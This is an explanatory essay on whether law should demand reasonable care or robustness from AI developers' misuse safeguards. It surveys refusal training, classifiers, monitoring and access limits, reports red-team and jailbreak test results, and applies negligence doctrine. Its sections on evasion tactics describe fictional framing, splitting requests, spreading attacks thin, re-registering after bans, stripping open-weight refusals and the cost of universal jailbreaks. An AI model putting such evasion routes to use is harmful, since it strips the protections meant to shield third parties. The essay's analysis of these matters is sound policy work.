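# Reasonable care versus robustness as the legal standard for AI misuse safeguards

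## What misuse safeguards are and what a legal standard can ask of them

A misuse safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from using an artificial intelligence (AI) model to cause harm. The companies that build the largest models train them to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users type and what the models answer, close abusive users' accounts, and limit some versions to vetted customers. Determined users can often get past these measures. If someone is harmed as a result, a court or regulator may have to decide whether the developer owed safeguards that withstand attack or only the precautions a reasonable developer would have taken, even if they failed.

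Robustness is how well a safeguard holds when someone is trying to defeat it. In law, reasonable care is what a reasonably prudent person or firm would do in the circumstances. A clever prompt can defeat a developer's safeguards even if the developer took every sensible precaution, and a careless developer can go years without facing a competent attacker. So a company will sometimes meet one standard and fail the other.

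### The layers a harmful request meets

Suppose a user asks a model for code that breaks into company servers through a flaw in a widely used program. The first obstacle is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model further on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing, until it turns down most requests of that sort. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, lists several such methods and leaves open whether they can reliably deliver robustness. The user can try to get around refusal training by rewording the request. Because the model learned to refuse from examples, it may refuse the plain request but answer one that looks unlike those examples, such as one that presents the break-in as a scene in a novel or splits it into innocent-looking pieces. A jailbreak is an input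 or series of inputs that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

Filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models called classifiers, that check the request before the main model answers it and check the answer before the user sees it. When the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the classifiers to pass suspect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model and to tell the user so. The would-be intruder now has to disguise the question from both the filter and the model, and may also have to disguise the code that comes back.

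Every filter lets some harmful requests through and stops some harmless ones, and a developer can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. Anthropic chose to stop more harmless requests, setting Fable 5's classifiers to block even those that were probably innocent. At launch the company reported that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, counting both harmful and harmless requests. Because the classifiers also block harmless requests, a person who gets past them has not necessarily obtained anything dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) therefore separates minor jailbreaks, which reach only probably harmless material, from narrow ones that unlock a specific harmful behavior and universal ones that unlock a whole class of them. The company had a reason to draw these distinctions. Days after the launch, the US government learned that Amazon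 researchers had got past the model's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic's own tests then found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the distinction between minor and more serious jailbreaks is sound.

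Monitoring tracks an account's behavior across requests. *Preventing AI Misuse*, by the Oxford research organization GovAI, describes the usual sequence, in which a user whose requests the filter keeps blocking may receive a warning, then reduced access, then a ban. One safeguard can also use information from another. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was trained so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Users lose some privacy under monitoring. Anthropic, for example, keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests so that no single one looks suspicious.

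Besides spreading requests thin, users can get around monitoring by registering again after a ban. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit summarized in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI deactivated the account, and the user opened a second one. OpenAI says it learned of the second account only after the user had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February. Futurism reports that the company has called the second account an evasion of its guardrails, while the plaintiffs stress in their lawsuits how quickly the user returned. In effect, the two sides disagree about how easy a safeguard can be to evade and still count as a safeguard.

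The outermost layer is restricted access, where the developer decides who may use a capability. Anthropic offers the model behind Fable 5 to a small group of vetted organizations as Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. OpenAI at first reserved Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions for selected testers. An attacker can get around this layer by lying about their identity or using the login of someone who passed the check. A developer that releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, gives up the outer layers. Whoever runs the model decides whether to filter or monitor it and can train away its refusals.

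A safeguard can also weaken without being changed, because attackers keep finding new jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, therefore includes "maintenance safeguards" in its guidance, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, alongside safeguards that protect the system and those that control access. Maintenance safeguards are meant to keep the others effective over time. Anthropic calls the stacking of imperfect layers "defense in depth". It says that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible, so it aims to make them slow and laborious enough to catch. If full robustness is impossible, a law requiring that no jailbreak ever succeed would effectively ban the release of capable models. A workable robustness standard has to specify how much resistance is enough, or who pays for the harm when safeguards fail.

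### Two kinds of case

Sometimes the user who gets past the safeguards is the one harmed. The best-known suits of this kind concern suicide. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, brought the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI, according to Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that filed it. In other cases the user harms someone else, as when a criminal uses code from a jailbroken model to empty a stranger's bank account. The Tumbler Ridge shooting is another case of harm to others, and the safeguard in dispute there is a ban.

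The developer's best reply depends on who is suing. Against a user or the user's family, the developer can point to what the user did and to the terms of service the user accepted. A stranger accepted no terms and may never have heard of the model, so the developer will point to the wrongdoer instead. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that a developer might argue that a user who jailbreaks the model breaks the chain of causation between the developer's conduct and the harm. American lawyers call such an intervening act a superseding cause. The lack of a contract does not defeat the stranger's claim, however. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that the duty to take reasonable care is owed to everyone whom an activity foreseeably puts at risk.

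### Four things a law can demand

A law about safeguards can demand any of four things from a developer. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. Follow and publish a process. The developer must test its safeguards, document the results, or publish a safety plan, and it complies by taking those steps. This is a process standard.
2. Take reasonable care. The developer must do what a prudent developer would do, and a court decides afterwards whether it did.
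3. Pass a measured test of resistance. The safeguards must reach a set result, such as keeping the success rate of a defined group of attacks below a fixed figure. This is a performance standard.
4. Pay for whatever harm results. The developer must compensate the victims however careful it was. This is strict liability.

In the earlier example of the request for break-in code, the developer has tested its filters and published the results, but a user finds a new jailbreak and a company loses its servers. Under the process standard, the developer has done nothing wrong. Under reasonable care, the outcome depends on whether a prudent developer would have done more. Under a performance standard, it depends on the safeguards' overall score. If the law allows 1% of attacks to succeed and the safeguards stay within that limit, the developer has complied even though this attack succeeded. Under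 strict liability, the developer pays for the company's loss.

The ranking is rough. A lenient test might require less than reasonable care does, and strict liability does not oblige anyone to build a safeguard, since a developer may release a poorly protected model and accept the risk of paying damages. That risk is limited because a company cannot pay more than it has. As van der Merwe and his co-authors point out, liability gives a firm no financial reason to guard against damage beyond that limit.

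Reasonable care is one of these four demands. A measured test demands robustness directly, and strict liability does so indirectly by making the developer pay for each harmful failure. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, doubt that measured tests suit general-purpose models. They argue that a regulator can set a performance standard only for a problem it can specify in advance and measure, and that these models have too many uses for that. They prefer management-based regulation, in which each firm identifies its own risks and sets internal standards under a regulator's oversight. Their objection has less force against a test confined to one well-defined danger, such as help with a biological weapon, and they accept that performance standards can work in narrow settings. Under process rules, however, firms can produce paperwork without making their products safer,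 which AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) calls "accountability theatre".

Real laws and guidelines often mix the four. The AI Security Institute recommends a process that includes measurement. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent and against whom, gathers evidence such as the results of simulated attacks, and then decides whether the evidence is sufficient by a threshold it sets itself. California's 2025 statute on frontier AI (the most capable models) combines demands in another way. Ketan Ramakrishnan observes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that it requires safety frameworks and incident reports, while the legislature's findings refer to developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risk.

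### Negligence, product liability, strict liability and regulation

A tort is a wrongful act or omission that injures someone and for which the injured person can sue, usually for money. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges have built it up case by case. Negligence is its most general form. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for the US Congress, a person who sues for negligence must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty, breached it, and thereby caused an injury that the law recognizes. Lawyers call these four elements duty, breach, causation and damage.

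Van der Merwe and his co-authors describe a company that releases a powerful model without checking how people might misuse it and without reasonably effective safeguards. A criminal then uses the model to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars' worth of damage. They think it plausible that existing law would make the company liable. The company owed a duty to people it foreseeably put at risk, and it breached that duty by taking no real precautions. If the company had installed filters and the criminal had found a jailbreak, the main dispute would be over breach, and a court would typically weigh the burden of stronger safeguards against the harm they could have prevented.

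Damage is easy to show here because the worm destroyed property. Courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as lost revenue. Causation is harder to show and has two parts. First, the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach. However careless the company was, the claim may fail here if a weaker model that anyone can use would have written the same worm, or if the criminal would have beaten reasonable safeguards too. Second, the claimant must show proximate cause, meaning that the breach and the injury are connected directly enough that the law should hold the defendant responsible. A defendant is typically liable only for injuries it could reasonably have anticipated.

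In a product liability case, the court looks at the product rather than the seller's conduct. According to the Congressional Research Service, the claimant generally has to prove that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective at the time of sale, and that the defect caused an injury. Liability is in principle strict, meaning the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. One reason courts give is that a business can bear or insure against the loss more easily than the consumer can. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how the law stayed strict for manufacturing defects, where one unit comes out wrong, but drifted toward negligence for defective designs and inadequate warnings. In a design case, the claimant must often show that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design. A weakness to jailbreaks is normally present in every copy of a model, so it looks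 like a matter of design, and a product claim over it may end up close to a negligence claim.

Strict liability in its full form applies to a short list of activities that courts consider abnormally dangerous. Gabriel Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. The blaster or owner pays for injuries even after taking reasonable precautions. Courts rarely add to the list. Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Product liability might also apply, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

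All of these claims reach a court only after someone has been harmed and sues. Under regulation, a legislature or agency sets the requirement in advance, and officials check whether firms meet it and can penalize those that do not, even if no jailbreak has yet hurt anyone. Lawsuits are more flexible, since a court can judge each safeguard on the facts of its case, while a written rule stays the same until it is revised. But lawsuits can take years, most viable claims settle before judgment, and claimants often lack the evidence they need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, especially because developers do not publish full information about their risk management. A rule that requires them to publish it can therefore help claimants in later lawsuits.

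Safety statutes also affect negligence suits. If a developer has violated a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, a court will often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Compliance is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive unless the legislature has said so. A developer that has filed every required report and published every required test can therefore still lose a negligence suit over a safeguard that failed.

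## How much attack current safeguards withstand

A court judging a failed safeguard would want to know how hard it was to break, whether competitors' safeguards were harder to break, and what the developer knew about the weakness before release. Government testers, AI companies and outside researchers published figures on these points in 2025 and 2026, though each group chose its own attackers and its own definition of a break.

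### What government testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023. Its experts pose as attackers and try to extract answers that the developer's policies forbid. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025, AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests, for every system it had tested. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. A claimant who shows only that someone jailbroke a model therefore proves little about whether its developer took reasonable care.

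The best safeguards have become much harder to break. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, by trying to get both to help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the older model using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the newer one took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. AISI counted a model as broken if it complied with a high share of the harmful requests its developer had trained it to refuse. This measure did not cover whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could follow them, so an attacker might break the safeguards and still get nothing usable.

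In 2026 AISI's testers also broke the safeguards against hacking in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, taking six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. The Decoder reports that it worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model carries out many steps on its own. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

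The next model, GPT-5.6, went through several rounds of testing. OpenAI reports in the model's system card, a public document on its abilities and safety tests, that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. The jailbroken model appeared to keep its hacking ability. OpenAI had given the testers the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the AI monitor that screens conversations, and live notice of what its classifiers flagged. A criminal would have none of this and would probably need longer.

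Claude Fable 5 has the strongest published record. More than 1,000 hours of testing in Anthropic's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, produced no universal jailbreak. AISI made progress towards one during brief testing before launch. Three weeks after launch, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak. It also reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation consider the safeguards extraordinarily strong, but gives no figures from their tests.

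0DIN found 11 lesser jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5, compared with 91 on Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Testing ended early when Anthropic suspended Fable 5, so 0DIN treats 11 as a minimum. 0DIN runs a bug bounty program and offers a tool for scanning models, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, and its count does not measure how much harm each jailbreak would allow.

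### The gap between developers

AISI does not name the models it compares, which limits the use of its figures against a particular defendant. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the California research nonprofit FAR.AI names the four models it tested. It built a toolkit that automatically recombines known jailbreak techniques, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against the models under identical conditions. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or cybersecurity. FAR.AI then estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find one.

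Finding an attack that worked in every field against Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's AI company, cost $58, and finding one for cybersecurity alone cost $24. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

GPT-5.6 withstood FAR.AI's toolkit, although AISI had repeatedly broken the model's safeguards within hours. These results are compatible because AISI's experts had privileged access and could adapt their attacks to what they saw, while FAR.AI's headline figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. Before releasing the model, OpenAI had also worked to block the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported. FAR.AI warns that its figures understate what skilled attackers can do. For some models, expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

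Every weakness FAR.AI discovered belongs to a known class of attack with an existing defense, which may be the most useful finding for a claimant. FAR.AI built its proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards entirely from defenses that developers already use in production. If a $58 attack leads to an injury, the developer will struggle to argue that nobody knew how to build better safeguards. A court would still ask what the missing defenses cost to run and how many harmless requests they block.

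The strength of a model's safeguards is also only weakly related to how advanced the model is. AISI compared models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources that developers put into building, testing and deploying them.

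### Why one model can produce very different results

Results vary partly because testers attack different layers. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the outer layers can matter. With blocking switched off, the best jailbreak it found let the model complete 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of hacking exercises, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed without the jailbreak. With blocking on, the same attack succeeded on 10% of tasks, and after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, it succeeded on none. A test of the model alone would have missed this protection, though the final result covers only that one jailbreak.

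Refusal rates often measure the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in production. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The jailbreak section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise covers the main model without those classifiers. The 59% figure therefore understates the share of attacks that GPT-5.6 stops in ordinary use.

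Resistance to attack is also harder to assess when a design sends risky requests to a weaker model, as Fable 5's does. The user still gets a response from Claude Opus 4.8, a capable model, so the remaining danger depends partly on Opus 4.8's own safeguards. Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks in Anthropic's published results, but Anthropic ran those tests in a mode that blocked requests outright, and nobody tried to evade the classifiers. The results show that the classifiers recognize undisguised requests, but do not measure resistance to attack or what a user could obtain from Opus 4.8.

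How much attack a safeguard withstands depends as much on the topic as on the layer. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, breaking one model's safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours. AISI reports that jailbreaks on other topics are often much easier to find. Developers build some monitors for a single topic, and they can block a topic more strictly if it has few innocent uses. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the harmful examples in a deliberately difficult biology test and 80.6% in the cybersecurity equivalent.

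Safeguards are incomplete even in biology. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of them, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with Sol's 99%. The 17% that Astra did not refuse is not a count of dangerous answers, because SecureBio had noted in its earlier assessment that a model's answers can vary substantially in risk.

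Persistence helps an attacker too. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts give an attacker a 63% chance of success. OpenAI accounts for this in a test where automated attackers adapt over many turns of conversation. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. Anthropic has run a similar test in which an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and could restart or rewind whenever the safeguards blocked it.

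Long conversations give an attacker more chances, and some of the lawsuits over chatbot users also concern safeguards that weaken as a conversation goes on. For a complex cyberattack, though, needing many turns can make the attack harder. OpenAI points out that serious hacking takes dozens to hundreds of turns. If each turn needs its own jailbreak, the attack takes more effort and the quality of the work drops. This is why testers care so much about universal jailbreaks, which an attacker can keep using.

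An attacker avoids most of these difficulties with an open-weight model, whose safeguards anyone can remove. AISI's experts broke the safeguards on such models about as quickly as those on poorly defended closed models, and much faster than those on well-defended ones. A developer also cannot fix copies it no longer hosts. Removing dangerous material from the training data may help, since the model then never learns it, but AISI considers it unclear how precise and effective this method can be.

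### What developers know at release

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after AISI had broken the model's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones, and OpenAI published that expectation in the system card. Four private testing firms had also spent more than a month looking for universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found.

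Four private firms found no jailbreak for GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to unlock forbidden behavior without much reducing the model's ability. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. OpenAI added protections against these jailbreaks before release and kept testing those protections. It also states that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type.

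These admissions would make it hard for either OpenAI or Anthropic to argue in court that it could not have foreseen a jailbreak. But knowing that some jailbreak probably exists is different from knowing of a particular one and leaving it open. A developer that fixed every attack its testers reported can say that it acted on what it knew. A claimant would answer that when testers break a product in every round, a few more repairs are not enough, and the developer should have delayed the release or restricted access. The published record supports parts of both arguments. A fuller record probably exists, because OpenAI says that an internal report with additional detail informed its decision to release GPT-5.6, and a claimant would want to see that report.

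### Robustness as a measured quantity

A law that requires a set level of resistance must specify how to measure it. The most familiar measure is the share of attacks that fail, which is easy to measure repeatedly but depends on the attacks in the set. OpenAI says it expected earlier models to score badly on its fixed test prompts because attacker models wrote those prompts specifically to defeat them. Developers can also train their models on known attacks. To check that Astra had learned more than its training examples, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to generate training data.

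A standard measured in hours of expert work or dollars of attacker spending comes closer to what safeguards can realistically achieve. AISI sees strong safeguards as a way to delay the point at which dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, which gives society time to prepare. But how much an attacker can do in an hour changes over time. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time in its automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and reported about 200,000 for one part of its testing of Astra. The lower figure does not necessarily mean that Astra was tested less thoroughly, because it covers only part of the testing and the automated attackers had become more efficient. If attackers keep improving, a legal threshold fixed in hours will become stricter even if its wording stays the same.

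Another option is to measure what a successful jailbreak gives the attacker. Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort an attack then requires, and how easily others could obtain the technique. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw made public in December 2021. The jailbreak would score as severe if no other tool could find the flaw at the time, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it. A court using such a scale would have to choose the date as of which it judges the jailbreak.

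To measure how much attack a safeguard withstands, someone must decide what counts as a break. Days after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, but Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. Any duty to test safeguards under attack, including the one in the EU's code of practice, depends on such definitions and on how much skill, time and inside information the testers have. If the testers find nothing, that shows only that they did not succeed with those resources.

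Safeguards also change after testing. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July 2026, it added a classifier that blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon's researchers had reported, but also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. In August it changed the biology safeguards, which cut the number of biology-related requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Figures from the June launch may therefore not describe the safeguards an attacker faced in September, and the parties to a lawsuit would first have to establish which version was running.

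## How negligence law judges a safeguard that can be broken

Once the parties have established which safeguards were running, the claimant in a negligence suit must prove that the developer breached its duty of reasonable care. A successful jailbreak alone does not prove a breach. Under California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, a person is negligent if they do something a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation, or fail to do something such a person would do. In practice, the claimant usually names a precaution the developer left out, such as another filter, and tries to persuade the jury that a careful developer would have taken it.

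The jury compares the developer with a hypothetical competent one. Bryan Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that unpaid hobbyists and paid experts must meet the same standard, so ignorance of a common technique is no excuse. But developers don't have to adopt new research that practitioners haven't taken up yet. A developer could therefore be negligent for lacking a defense that all its rivals use, but probably not for lacking one that first appeared in a research paper a month before launch.

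### Weighing a precaution against the harm it prevents

The best-known method for deciding whether a precaution was worth taking comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944, the *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier, loaded with flour. Two men from a tug adjusted its mooring lines badly, and it drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in its hull. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore the evening before and nobody noticed the leak. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame.

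Hand found no general rule in the earlier cases, because the care a barge owner owes depends on three quantities: the probability P that the barge breaks away, the loss L if it does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L. P rises if a storm threatens or the harbor is crowded. B includes more than wages, since an attendant must be able to go ashore at times. The court held that, in a busy wartime harbor, the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. The owner therefore recovered only two-thirds of the loss from the sinking.

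Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the useful comparison is between the cost of a precaution and the expected loss it removes. If P₀ is the chance of harm without the precaution and P₁ the chance with it, a developer must take the precaution when

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L.

In a hypothetical case, a developer protects its model with one filter, and each year there is a 2% chance that someone gets past it and causes $2 billion of harm. A second filter would cost $20 million a year and cut the chance to 0.8%. It would prevent $24 million of expected harm a year (1.2% of $2 billion), which is more than it costs, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent. A further layer would cost $30 million a year and cut the chance from 0.8% to 0.3%. It would prevent only $10 million of expected harm a year, so the developer does not have to add it.

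With the second filter in place, $16 million of expected harm a year remains (0.8% of $2 billion). Victims bear this residual risk. If the harm occurs, they have no negligence claim against the developer, even if the developer calculated the 0.8% in advance and the further layer would have stopped the attack.

The outcome can depend on which precaution the claimant names. Together, the second filter and the further layer would cost $50 million and save $34 million. A claimant who argued that the developer should have installed both would lose, but one who argued only for the second filter would win.

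The burden also includes what users lose when a safeguard blocks harmless requests. Suppose the second filter would also deprive users of $5 million a year in useful answers. Its burden is then $25 million, and the developer may leave it out. Ramakrishnan considers this a strength of negligence law, because general-purpose models benefit many people besides the developer and its customers, and a court can weigh those benefits. But counting users' losses also gives developers an argument for weak filters, and outsiders will find that argument hard to check.

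Reasonable care can be very demanding when the possible harm is large enough. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a catastrophe would cost $200 billion. A $50 million safety program leaves a 0.5% chance of it, and a $200 million program leaves 0.1%. The more expensive program reduces the expected loss by a further $800 million for at most $200 million more, so under the Hand formula a developer that chose the cheaper one would be negligent.

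Courts rarely have such numbers in real cases. Testers report how many hours or dollars it takes to break a safeguard, but the yearly chance of harm also depends on how many people try and what they do if they succeed. Small errors in the estimates can also change the result. If the second filter in the invented example cut the risk to 1.1% instead of 0.8%, it would save $18 million and the developer would not need it. Hand offered his algebra only as a possible way to make the idea clearer, and California's jury instruction contains no formula. Most jurors will weigh the same considerations roughly, already knowing that the injury happened.

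The size of the reduction also affects causation. The second filter would prevent 60% of the expected harm, so without better evidence about the particular attack, a claimant can argue that the filter would more likely than not have stopped it. A weaker filter that cut the risk from 2% to 1.2% would prevent only 40%. If that filter cost less than $16 million, leaving it out would be negligent, but the claimant might still lose on causation. Courts sometimes relax this requirement. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), where the court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

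### When the whole industry does the same

A developer whose safeguard fails will often reply that its competitors' safeguards are no better. Hand dealt with a similar defense fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank the last barge of each tow off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had predicted strengthening winds, and four other tows had taken shelter in time. The tugs' crews missed the forecasts because the only radios aboard were the masters' private sets, which did not work. Only one company in the trade supplied its tugs with radios.

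In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) held tugs liable for lacking working radios. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new and available devices. A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and gave a tug with a heavy tow warnings it could not get otherwise. Industry custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive.

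In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand said there was "no custom at all" regarding radios, because some tugs had them and others did not. He concluded that where some had thought the device necessary, the court could at least say that they were right and the others too slack. The case is still often read as one in which a court overruled an industry's custom. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes sailing without a radio as common practice at the time.

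That narrower ground is enough for many claims about jailbreaks, because every weakness FAR.AI found in its comparison of models had a known defense. A developer without those defenses is in a similar position to the tug owner without radios. If all developers share a weakness, the claimant has to rely on Hand's broader statement and show that a defense was already available but nobody had adopted it.

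Competitors' decisions can also be evidence of how serious a risk looked at the time. Hand gave weight to the masters who had taken shelter in the same weather, because they were impartial experts who had acted on their opinions. Similarly, if one company restricts a model's hacking functions to vetted customers and another offers comparable functions to everyone, a claimant can cite the first company's restriction as evidence against the second. The second company can answer that the first had commercial reasons for the restriction or had weaker safeguards.

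Ignoring industry custom tends to hurt a developer more than following it helps. Under New Mexico's model jury instruction (NMOneSource), compliance with industry customs or standards is evidence of ordinary care but is not conclusive. Failure to follow safety standards and best practices is generally strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. Hand did not always set custom aside, though, and in *Carroll Towing* he left open whether it should control if barge owners customarily left their barges unattended at night.

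### Published standards, statutes and test results

Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have legal force in the United States, because courts can use them to decide what reasonable practice is. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The argument is sound, but the framework would not help a jury much with a broken filter. Choi points out that the framework lists broad aims such as safety and resilience, leaves metrics and thresholds to "human judgment", and acknowledges a lack of consensus on how to measure risks reliably. A claimant could cite it against a developer that did no testing, but it would be little help in arguing that a developer that tested for a month should have tested for three.

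Developers' own safety frameworks can be more specific, setting out which tests and safeguards a company will apply as its models become more dangerous. If a company promised outside testing and then skipped it, a claimant can argue that the company had itself judged the precaution affordable and worthwhile. Keeping a modest promise is weaker evidence for the defense, because Hand wrote that a trade may never set its own tests of prudence, and the same reasoning applies to a single company.

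Violating a statute usually carries more weight than breaking a promise. The *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), an influential summary of American case law, gives the rule that most states follow. Someone who violates a statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute is designed to prevent the type of accident that occurred and the victim belongs to the group it protects. Lawyers call this negligence per se. Suppose a state wanted to protect computer systems and passed a law requiring developers to test their safeguards against hacking. If a developer released a model without running the tests and a criminal used it to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital would not have to prove that a careful developer would have run them. It would still have to prove that running them would have prevented the attack.

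One of the Restatement's excuses for violating a statute covers people who took reasonable care in trying to comply. This excuse matters for any law that sets a required level of robustness. If a statute required safeguards to stop 99% of a defined set of attacks, and a developer worked carefully toward that figure but reached only 97%, a regulator might still fine the developer. But because of the excuse, a jury in a negligence suit would still have to decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care. If a legislature wanted victims to recover damages whenever a developer missed the threshold, it would have to say so in the statute.

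Even a developer that met the threshold could still lose, because courts treat regulatory standards as minimum levels of care, according to *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*. In the invented example above, if the single filter satisfied the statute, a jury could still find the developer negligent for leaving out the second filter.

The developer's own test results may be the most important evidence, and they can help either side. In the suit over Adam Raine's death, OpenAI answered that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including with "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health", and that the model had passed. The complaint alleges that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Ramakrishnan, who cites both documents, observes that a record of testing can show diligence but can also help prove causation and show that the company knew of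 the danger. Such knowledge may expose the company to punitive damages, which courts can award in addition to compensation when a defendant was recklessly indifferent to others. That risk might discourage a company from testing, but a jury can also find it negligent for failing to run tests that a careful developer would have run.

### Releasing a model with a known weakness

In an essay for the magazine *Noema*, written before OpenAI released GPT-5, Weil doubts that such knowledge would matter much. He predicts that a developer that did all the standard fine-tuning, evaluations and red-teaming (simulated attacks) would probably escape liability if someone jailbroke the model to run a massive internet scam, even if its engineers knew that the guardrails would probably fail. Courts, he argues, examine breach narrowly. When the driver of an SUV hits someone, a court considers whether the driver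 was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, Weil expects courts to examine a developer's precautions but not its decision to train and release the model.

Part of this prediction is hard to reconcile with *The T.J. Hooper*. Weil writes that developers are liable only for omitting "well-established" precautions, but the court held the tugs liable for lacking radios, which were not well established on coastal tugs in 1928. Standard red-teaming would be good evidence of care, but a jury could still find that the developer had left out a cheap and available defense.

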